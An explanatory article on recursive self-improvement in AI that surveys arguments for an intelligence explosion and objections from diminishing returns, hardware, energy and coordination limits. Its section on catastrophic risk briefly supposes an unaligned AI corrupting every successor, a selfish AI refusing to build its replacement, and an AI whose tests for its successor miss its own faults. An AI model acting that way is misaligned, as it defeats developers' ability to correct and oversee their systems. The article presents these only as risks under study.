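# Recursive self-improvement in AI: the argument for rapid capability gains and the objections from human learning, hardware and energy

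## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tentatively traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was using it by 2001. The subject remained theoretical until language models could write code. By May 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

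People disagree about what would happen if AI systems kept improving themselves. Some expect very fast gains, since a machine that can find and fix its own mistakes might also get better at doing so. Others expect the process to slow down, citing how long people take to learn, the growing difficulty of research as it advances, and the supply of chips and electricity.

### How developers make and improve a model

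A present-day AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. A training program sets the weights by showing the network examples, comparing its output with the correct output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers run the network through billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is not yet good at doing what people ask. Post-training refines it, partly with worked examples and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training program adjusts the weights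 according to the attempt's score.

People can produce that score by rating answers, but this is slow. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can often produce it instead. A verifier is anything that can tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a proof checker, a software test or the score of a game. Most verifiers cost little to run, so a model can practise against them over and over.

Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Developers can still improve its performance by surrounding it with software, usually called scaffolding or a harness, that gives it tools, a memory and the ability to work through many steps. Every model is also built from a recipe, which includes the layout of the network, the choice of data, the training algorithm and the way of scoring attempts. Researchers change the recipe by testing ideas in small training runs and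 using those that work in a large run.

Recursive self-improvement takes compute, meaning calculation, and it matters which kind is scarce. Training compute goes into making a model, experiment compute into testing research ideas, and inference compute into running a model, including running it as a researcher. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. They put the shares for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax at about 12% and 23%, with wide error bars. The rest of the spending went to such things as experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. An AI that had good ideas for improving AI would still need chips to test them.

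Better training methods, like extra chips, let a developer do more with the same hardware budget. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, though text prediction is a rather narrow measure.

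### Three levels of correction

Much of the argument depends on what an AI gains when it corrects a mistake. Suppose a model writes a program for training a small network, and the program drops the last example in every batch of data. When a test fails, the model reads the error message, finds the faulty line and fixes it. This is answer correction, which means finding and fixing a mistake in one piece of work without changing the system that did the work. The model's weights stay the same, so it may well make the same mistake in a new session.

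Next, the developers gather the faulty program, the repair and the test result, add many thousands of similar cases, and train the model on them. The model then drops the last example less often, and perhaps makes fewer counting errors of other kinds. Learner improvement is any such change to the system itself, in its weights or the software around it, that leads to fewer mistakes later. A written reminder would also count if that software loaded it at the start of every session.

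Then the model works on the training procedure. It finds that it always solves some of the practice problems and never solves others, so it learns little from either group, and it writes a rule for choosing the problems in between. The next model reaches the same skill with half the practice. This is method improvement, a change in how developers build or train systems that makes later improvements come faster. The gain applies to anything the next model learns by that procedure, not just to fixing bugs.

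In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 research papers by what the system improves: its behaviour in use, its weights through training, the evaluator that scores it, or the research process. They criticise labels such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" for grouping together very different ambitions. The evaluator has its own category because every other kind of improvement depends on some signal of what counts as better.

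An AI model can easily improve software without improving itself. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's systems a thousandfold, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes themselves did not make Claude more capable. For a model to learn from such repairs, developers have to train it on them, and a test that confirms a repaired program works cannot confirm that the model learned the right lesson. After training on repairs to a counting program, for example, the model may have learned to count properly or only to pass tests of that kind.

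An AI system that gets better at programming does not necessarily get better at inventing training methods. Checking a bug fix can take seconds, but checking a training method means training a model with it, and a trial on a small model can mislead. Anthropic ran into this when it gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the scoring scale, 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not carry over cleanly to models at production scale, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Chen and colleagues also cite "scientific amnesia" in automated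 research, where a system's behaviour improves from one campaign to the next but it builds up no knowledge of method.

An improvement in method may not help produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code works at 50% efficiency, an AI can double its speed, but no further speedup is possible after that.

### Narrow and wide definitions

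Writers disagree about how much of this counts as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". By that definition, recursive self-improvement had not begun in mid-2026, as the company said.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term more broadly. He applies it whether people do almost all of the work or none of it, whether a system edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch, and whether the gains explode, speed progress up by some multiple, or fizzle out. His examples of AI helping with AI research go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has been going on for a decade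 or has yet to start, because they define it differently.

Older definitions also varied. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a collection from the literature, includes a 2014 definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an early AI designs an improved version of itself, and a related 2013 definition by Yudkowsky that also covers faster computers. Ord includes hardware too. In his account, an AI might help develop better tools for making chips, design better chips for existing factories, make pre-training cheaper, adjust its own weights or rewrite its harness. He calls the time for one cycle of such a loop the generation time. It ranges from seconds for a harness, through months for a better pre-training method, to decades for a new way of printing chips.

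Cunningham and colleagues avoid the dispute. They remark that a definition that requires only some contribution to one's own improvement could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, and they prefer to study more precisely defined things. Their complaint is fair, but the broad definition is useful in practice because it leaves open the disputed questions of whether progress speeds up and whether people drop out of the work.

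### Loops, automation, acceleration and explosion

People often use "recursive self-improvement" for four different ideas, which Cunningham and colleagues define separately. One is a feedback loop, which exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input to it tomorrow. Computing has had one for decades, because engineers use computers to design computers, and AI has long had them too. We can't infer how strong a loop is from the fact that it exists.

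AI research is automated when AI does the work. By one definition, it becomes automatable when AI can make technical improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people after that point, because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or compute. Each doubling of a recipe's efficiency, for example, would have to take less time than the one before. A recipe whose efficiency doubles every year for ten years ends up about a thousand times more efficient, but its progress is not accelerating in this sense because its growth rate has not changed.

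Fully automating AI research would not guarantee that progress accelerates. Progress could still slow down if each discovery were harder than the last by more than the AI researchers had improved. It could also accelerate for a while with people still doing some of the work, if AI made a fixed number of them productive enough.

"Intelligence explosion" usually refers loosely to a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capabilities rise at an accelerating rate. Cunningham and colleagues use a much stricter definition, in which capabilities, as modeled by equations, go to infinity in finite time. Ord, who also works with such equations, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The usual view is that the model stops matching reality before that point.

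Whether AI progress is accelerating also depends on how it is measured. Much of the evidence uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on 41 tests into one scale and gives more weight to success on harder tests. The research organisation Epoch AI fixes the scale's units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the later GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores and changes in how fast scores rise are meaningful. The index's statistical method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), simplifies by representing everything a model can do with a single number.

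Ord points out that whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the usual rating system. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody has settled which scale is the natural one for intelligence, so a claim that AI is accelerating needs to specify the scale. A single measure can also hide uneven progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and in their models the narrow ones can accelerate while the broad ones do not.

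### Where the two sides part

One disagreement is about what human learning implies for machines. A few children reach expert level in chess or mathematics years before everyone else. If they do this mainly by learning better from the same material, machines may also have a lot of room to learn faster. The case for rapid gains looks weaker if even these children need years of practice and good teachers, though limits on a child's brain may not apply to a computer.

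The argument for rapid gains depends on a system's skill at finding mistakes leading to faster learning and then to better methods, so that it progresses from dropping a training example to designing a new training procedure. Sceptics doubt that this process gets far where there is no reliable way to check the system's work, because a learner cannot fix errors it has no way to detect.

Another disagreement is about returns to research, or whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find or uses up an easy one and leaves the hard ones. This is the most mathematical part of the dispute, and small differences in the returns determine whether self-improvement takes off or dies away.

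Hardware and energy can also limit the pace of improvement. Better algorithms can get more out of existing chips, but new factories and power lines take years to build. Anthropic lists chip fabrication and electricity grid expansion among the things that might stall the trend, though it thinks a stall is unlikely. Yet even in the future it describes, where AI systems build their successors without human help, the pace depends on how much compute is available and how quickly those systems find ways to use less of it.

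## The argument that self-improvement would speed up on its own

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, returned to the idea of self-designing machines several times. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he predicted that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) outlined a way to do this. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scale it up to that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, to that of the baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine.

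The best-known version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

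Good guessed in 1962 that all this would happen by 1978, and in 1965 that it would probably happen before 2000. He was wrong both times, but that doesn't refute the argument, which is about what happens once the machine exists. The argument's weak point is its claim of an "explosion", since machines can keep getting better at a slowing rate.

### Seed AI

Good's argument starts with a machine already better than the best human designers. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a lower starting point, which he called a seed AI. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. It might begin with very little intelligence, as long as it can work on the part of itself that does the improving. According to the Alignment Forum's *Recursive self improvement*, an agent that only improves itself makes steady gains, while one that improves its ability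 to improve gains more with each step. Yudkowsky thought human history had no real equivalent, because people invented writing and science with brains much the same as those of ten thousand years ago.

In a December 2008 post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process turned on itself in this way should either flatline or "FOOM", and that anything resembling the pace of human progress was extremely unlikely. Steady progress would require each improvement to make possible further improvements worth very close to the same amount. If they are worth half as much, the total gain (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) never exceeds twice the original. If they are worth one and a half times as much, the tenth round after the original improvement yields almost 58 times the original gain.

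In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson challenged this argument with the example of Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart's team developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s and planned to use its tools to build better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Yudkowsky answered that the important factor was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work, and that Engelbart's tools did not change the people who did most of the thinking.

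The idea of a seed AI fits current systems only loosely. The Alignment Forum entry predicted that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than systems designed for it, and nobody can read and tidy up a model's weights as they could source code. But AI systems can already write much of the ordinary software that trains a model.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out in numbered steps so that an opponent would have to say which one fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued as follows:

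1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI of that last kind before too long.

Chalmers deliberately chose loose deadlines, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also makes every step conditional on nothing stopping intelligent systems from using their ability to build intelligent systems. A war or a decision not to go ahead could stop them.

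Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it too. They might also copy the workings of a brain in software. Premise 2 depends on whether people reach human-level AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one that is easy to improve. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, since parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer, as developers now do with every new model.

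Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing other intelligent systems rises in proportion. If each system can build one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point.

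Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the obstacles built into the process. He replies that a 10% gain might well lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%, as the gap between Turing and an average person suggests. He adds that the thesis has to hold only for enough generations and for one type of system. These replies make the premise plausible, but they do not measure the returns.

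Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence", which may not name any single thing. This version requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where a better programmer can build a still better one. It also requires other abilities that people care about to improve along with it. It is an open question whether skill at programming would bring skill at science or at making peace, though Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would improve. He thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is motivation, because people or the machines themselves might choose not to build the next system.

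### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of the process as a fraction. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives it as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which the system supplies most of the effort.

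After the crossover, effort, the top of the fraction, grows as the system does. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls instead, each doubling takes less time than the last. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the growth in effort, and intelligence climbs by the same amount each year.

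Bostrom expected effort to increase even before the crossover, because a human-level machine would attract money and talent. He also thought recalcitrance could be low. A machine that had just reached human level might quickly learn a great deal by reading the whole internet, or its owners might buy it far more hardware. He concluded that the step from human level to radical superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not exclude decades.

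The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on how its two terms change. The reading guide finds the case for a fast transition weak. It notes that Bostrom has to assume both that recalcitrance does not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence and that a project can come to supply most of its own inputs. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. Current developers have also used up some of Bostrom's easy gains, since their models get enormous amounts of text and hardware well before they match people at everything.

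### The argument from error correction

Another version of the argument starts from mistakes. Suppose the model that kept dropping the last example in every batch of training data now helps write its successor's training code.

A self-improving model begins by finding faults in its own work. This assumes that it can recognize them, either because a test exposes them or because it is better at judging code than at writing it. Tests can catch a bug that drops an example, but there is no comparable test for whether a research question was badly chosen.

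Next, training on the corrected answers has to improve the model itself without introducing new faults elsewhere.

The better model then finds faults that the old one missed. This requires it to be better at detecting faults as well as at writing code, and the remaining faults must not be so well hidden that they cancel out the gain. They could easily be that well hidden, because the obvious faults are fixed first.

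If all this holds, each round removes more faults than the last. Say there are 1,000 faults and the first model finds 10% of them. If the detection rate doubles with each new model, the first three rounds remove 100, then 180, then 288. If the rate stays at 10%, they remove 100, then 90, then 81, so the code still improves, but more slowly each round.

Alternatively, each round might remove the same number of faults in less time. This assumes that a better model speeds up most of the round. If finding the faults takes a day and training the next model takes three months, a model that finds them in an hour barely shortens the round.

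Even the accelerating loop runs out of faults after a few rounds, so the argument also depends on finding new mistakes worth fixing. Its defenders can reply that a more reliable system takes on longer and harder work, where it makes new mistakes. A model that goes wrong on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. Halving the error rate raises that to about 138 steps. This is a good reason to expect a model that makes fewer mistakes to be capable of a wider range of work, provided that long tasks are made up of steps like those in short tasks.

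### Researchers who run on the computers they design

A machine could also speed up research just by thinking faster. The simplest example comes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky that Chalmers quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once human-level AI systems do that work, the first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the next in six months. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and the total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, would approach four years but never pass it.

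The example assumes that all of the work is thinking. If six months of every cycle were spent making chips, and smarter designers could not shorten that, the time between doublings would level off at roughly six months. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete and no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends.

Chalmers credits the underlying idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. He reasoned that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones.

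Solomonoff turned this into two equations. The first sets the research community's growth rate equal to yearly spending multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys. The second makes the percentage growth in computing power per dollar proportional to the size of the community. Under these equations, the community's size reaches infinity in a finite time for any spending above zero. This takes about four and a half years if yearly spending could buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community at starting prices. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that budget and about 21 and a half with a hundredth. Cutting spending by a factor of 100 delays the result by only 17 years because most of the growth comes from the feedback between community size and computing power per dollar.

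Solomonoff thought the equations would break down before that point, most likely because costs could not keep falling without new technologies as radical as the transistor had been. Still, he thought it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold within 11 years.

### The advantages of digital minds

People who expect fast progress often argue that a digital mind would have advantages over any human learner. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading guide to an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, lists several. A digital mind could have far more components than fit inside a skull, and they could switch about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. But a machine with parts a million times faster would not necessarily do research a million times faster. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to do a great many calculations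 at once despite its advantage in speed.

The ability to copy AI systems may matter more. People cannot pass their expertise to newborns, so every generation has to learn again. Solomonoff observed that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train but the next would cost very little, because the owners could copy the first machine's memory into it. Every copy of a language model already has the same weights, so it starts with everything the original learned. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

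Copies can also pool what they learn. Good pointed out that human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow, while machines could connect closely enough to act as one. Solomonoff argued that a machine with the capacity of many people would be more productive than that many separate people, because all its parts would have quick access to one another.

Finally, engineers can copy a digital mind, unlike a child's brain. They can easily try a change on the copy, measure the result, and return to the original if the change fails.

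### Replies to the expected bottlenecks

In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg listed possible limits on how fast intelligence could amplify itself, including investment, slow experiments and the supply of hardware. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, answered him point by point. They assumed an AI that matched the best human researchers and could understand its own design. They defined an explosion as a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level.

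They expected money to stop being a problem once such a machine existed, because companies and governments would compete to develop it. This looks right, and the investment began before human-level AI existed.

Loosemore and Goertzel took the objection about slow experiments more seriously. Some research, like pregnancy, might take a fixed amount of time no matter how many people are involved. But they noted that companies complained that good researchers were expensive and scarce, not that physical processes were too slow. They argued that it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of its talent and of its experiments at the same time, so more researchers would surely find faster ways to experiment. This is a good argument that there is some room for faster research, but it does not show that there is room for a thousandfold increase, and Loosemore and Goertzel admitted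 that nobody knows where the limit lies.

If the AI found its own software too complicated to improve, they said, it could move to faster hardware instead. If the first such AI needed a supercomputer, its owners could make perhaps hundreds of copies within a couple of years, but not a million, which would slow the early stages until costs fell. They thought limits on communication inside a single mind might restrict how deeply it could think, but would not stop it from thinking faster. Brain signals are so slow that the same design in silicon and copper might run a thousand times faster before the speed of light became a problem.

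Several of these replies assume that the AI can always get faster hardware. If chips turn out to be hard to speed up or slow to make, all of those replies become weaker.

### Why speed matters for catastrophic risk

The speed of self-improvement would affect how well people could deal with its dangers. Loosemore and Goertzel compared an AI that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. The underlying process might be much the same, but in the slower case governments, companies and individuals would have time to adapt. Solomonoff asked his readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving in a single year. He thought people had used nuclear energy badly even with many years to think about it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that there would be no time for long deliberation or slow trial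 and error.

Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Suppose a company's safety team needs three months to test a new model. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, the company will make as much progress during the tests as it used to make in two and a half years. AI systems could help with the testing too, so the outcome depends on which kind of work they speed up more. Public debate and legislation are likely to lag in any case, because they depend on people reaching agreement.

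Faster progress could also mean larger jumps from one model to the next. When models improve gradually, a moderately capable one may cause harm that people can learn from before a much more capable one arrives. Ord argues that large jumps would remove that opportunity. They would also widen the gap between the leading developer and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that one developer ends up with most of the power.

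He also warns that a single unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it. Chalmers points out that an AI's values may well shape those of the systems it builds. He hoped to use this by giving early systems good values, but bad values would be passed on in the same way. Good noticed in 1962 that a selfish AI might refuse to build its own replacement, but he thought people could get around this by letting the machine improve itself instead. An AI could also do damage without bad intentions. If it wrote the tests for its successor, it could fail to test for a fault that it could not see in itself, and the successor might then do the same.

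## The argument that self-improvement would slow down or stall

Sceptics doubt that AI self-improvement would keep speeding up, though few deny that AI systems can help build better ones. Some expect AI to do more of the research while progress continues at about its old pace. Some expect progress to speed up for a while and then fade as the easy improvements run out. Others say only that progress must level off somewhere, which could be far above human ability. This last view is compatible with most fears about an intelligence explosion, so it matters how early the slowdown would come under each argument.

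### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he rejects the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours.

Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years. Most advocates therefore rely on hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a fixed date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such a claim is so implausible at the outset that only very strong evidence could make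 it credible, and he warns against assuming that past growth curves will continue. A 1960 model of world population predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, but growth slowed.

The warning is sound, but a thousandfold increase in twenty years would hardly be a stall, and change could be alarming even without hyperbolic growth.

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s it produced fewer than one. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. Even a small loss of productivity in each round of self-improvement would become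 very large over many rounds.

Many defenders of the argument for rapid gains accept that ideas are getting harder to find but still expect acceleration, because the researchers are also improving. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) measures the overall returns to AI research with a single number, r. Each 1% added to the total research done so far, after allowing for duplicated work, changes the technology's growth rate by (r − 1)%. If r is 1.2, the growth rate rises by 0.2% each time and the acceleration sustains itself even as ideas get harder to find, whereas if r is 0.8, the growth rate falls by 0.2% each time. We can't tell from examples in medicine whether r is above or below 1 for AI research.

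Thorstad next argues that bottlenecks would slow self-improvement. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole computation never runs more than ten times as fast. Self-improvement has slow parts too, such as building chip factories and generating electricity. Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad on one point, since it shows that capabilities cannot reach infinity in finite time if every round of improvement takes some minimum time, however much each round adds. But even if a bottleneck capped the speedup at tenfold, developers could still make a decade of progress in a year.

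### Whether more computing means more intelligence

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in each of five fields: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

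In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten used computer chess to model self-improvement. Chess ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, and its intelligence grows like T × log T, where T is time. Between year 10 and year 100 it would rise by a factor of 20, compared with 10 under linear growth. That is slight acceleration, far short of an explosion. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way but said nobody could be sure.

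One reply is that these results depend on the scale, and Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially. One candidate is the length of task a model can finish without a mistake. That length doubles each time the model's error rate per step halves, even though each halving improves accuracy by less than the last. For self-improvement, the useful measure would be how much faster a better system finds further improvements, and neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure this.

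### Thorstad's objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the gap between Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, doesn't show whether returns stay high through many generations. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

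Both points are good. Chalmers can still reply, as he did, that the thesis only needs to hold for enough generations, but he then needs evidence that it holds for those generations.

The objection to Bostrom concerns his assumption about past progress. He supposed that machines had been doubling in capability every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant. With steady doubling, the rate of change rises in proportion to intelligence, I. That rate equals effort divided by recalcitrance, so if effort was constant, recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/I. If the machine then supplies the effort, effort also rises in proportion to I. The rate of change becomes proportional to I divided by 1/I, or I², and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time.

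Thorstad denies that effort was constant. Economists estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more on research. He also denies that intelligence doubled whenever the hardware did. Together, these corrections imply that recalcitrance was rising, in which case Bostrom's formula might not give even exponential growth. They remove the historical support for the curve that rises to infinity, although figures for chips don't show how hard it is to improve software.

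Thorstad considers Bostrom's other suggestions, such as training a system on a vast library, plausible but limited. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. That comparison is a little unfair, since no single person has read more than a small fraction of the collection.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves named the idea of rising difficulty the "complexity brake". They argue, in a passage the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Their main example is the human brain, where evolution has shaped every circuit individually.

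Allen was answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes his argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from understanding the brain, copying brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objected that he gave too little evidence about rates of progress for anyone to judge.

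Developers have since avoided much of this difficulty, because a training program sets a language model's weights and they can build the model without understanding it, or the brain, in detail. Science also sometimes gets simpler, as one of Kling's readers pointed out, citing Newton.

A more general version of the argument still holds. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that even exponential improvement in AI might not be enough if the problems it must solve get harder even faster. A system could also keep improving itself forever without passing a fixed limit, if each gain were half the size of the last.

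However, the total of shrinking gains does not always have a limit. In one of Ord's examples, the gains shrink to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first, and their total grows without bound. If the time per round shrinks slightly faster than the gains do, the total reaches infinity in finite time. The example has limited use in forecasting, since after a million rounds the total is only about 14 times the first gain.

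### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who trains language models, applied the complexity brake argument to current AI development in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026). He accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but he expects friction to offset much of the benefit, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

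One source of friction is that AI can automate too narrow a range of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error at predicting text, but a better score does not always make a model more useful. Lambert thinks more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially in doing so without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers balance many measures of performance at once.

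Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert uses Amdahl's law, the rule from computer design behind Thorstad's nine-tenths example. If 90% of a project can run in parallel, ten agents make it about 5.3 times as fast, a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast, and even ten thousand make it slightly less than ten times as fast. In practice the agents also repeat one another, since similar models tend to have similar ideas. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day.

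The last source of friction is company politics. People decide who gets compute, and Lambert doubts that they will let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of it without supervision.

Some of these limits come from human managers, so a company could loosen them by letting agents assign work to other agents. Lambert expects the agents to run into the same coordination problem, but he bases this on his experience of how laboratories work and does not measure how much is lost. Whether progress looks "more linear than exponential" also depends on the scale used to measure it. His point about parallel work is harder to dispute, and it means that a company with ten thousand automated researchers should not expect anything close to ten thousand times the progress.

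Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, reached a similar view in September 2026. He expects that AI could do every task people know how to specify without causing a sudden jump, because people would still do the hard-to-define work between those tasks. He cites software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all of the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam is also sceptical of recursive self-improvement.

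### Loops of similar agents

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that AI agents with the same training converge on similar tasks, and that a closed loop of such agents needs varied input to make progress. He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes a howl.

Training may narrow the range of AI models' abilities. Reinforcement learning with a verifier rewards models for answers that a program can check. It has made them much better at mathematics and coding, but not necessarily at choosing research questions. Benchmarks made up of checkable tasks would not measure that ability.

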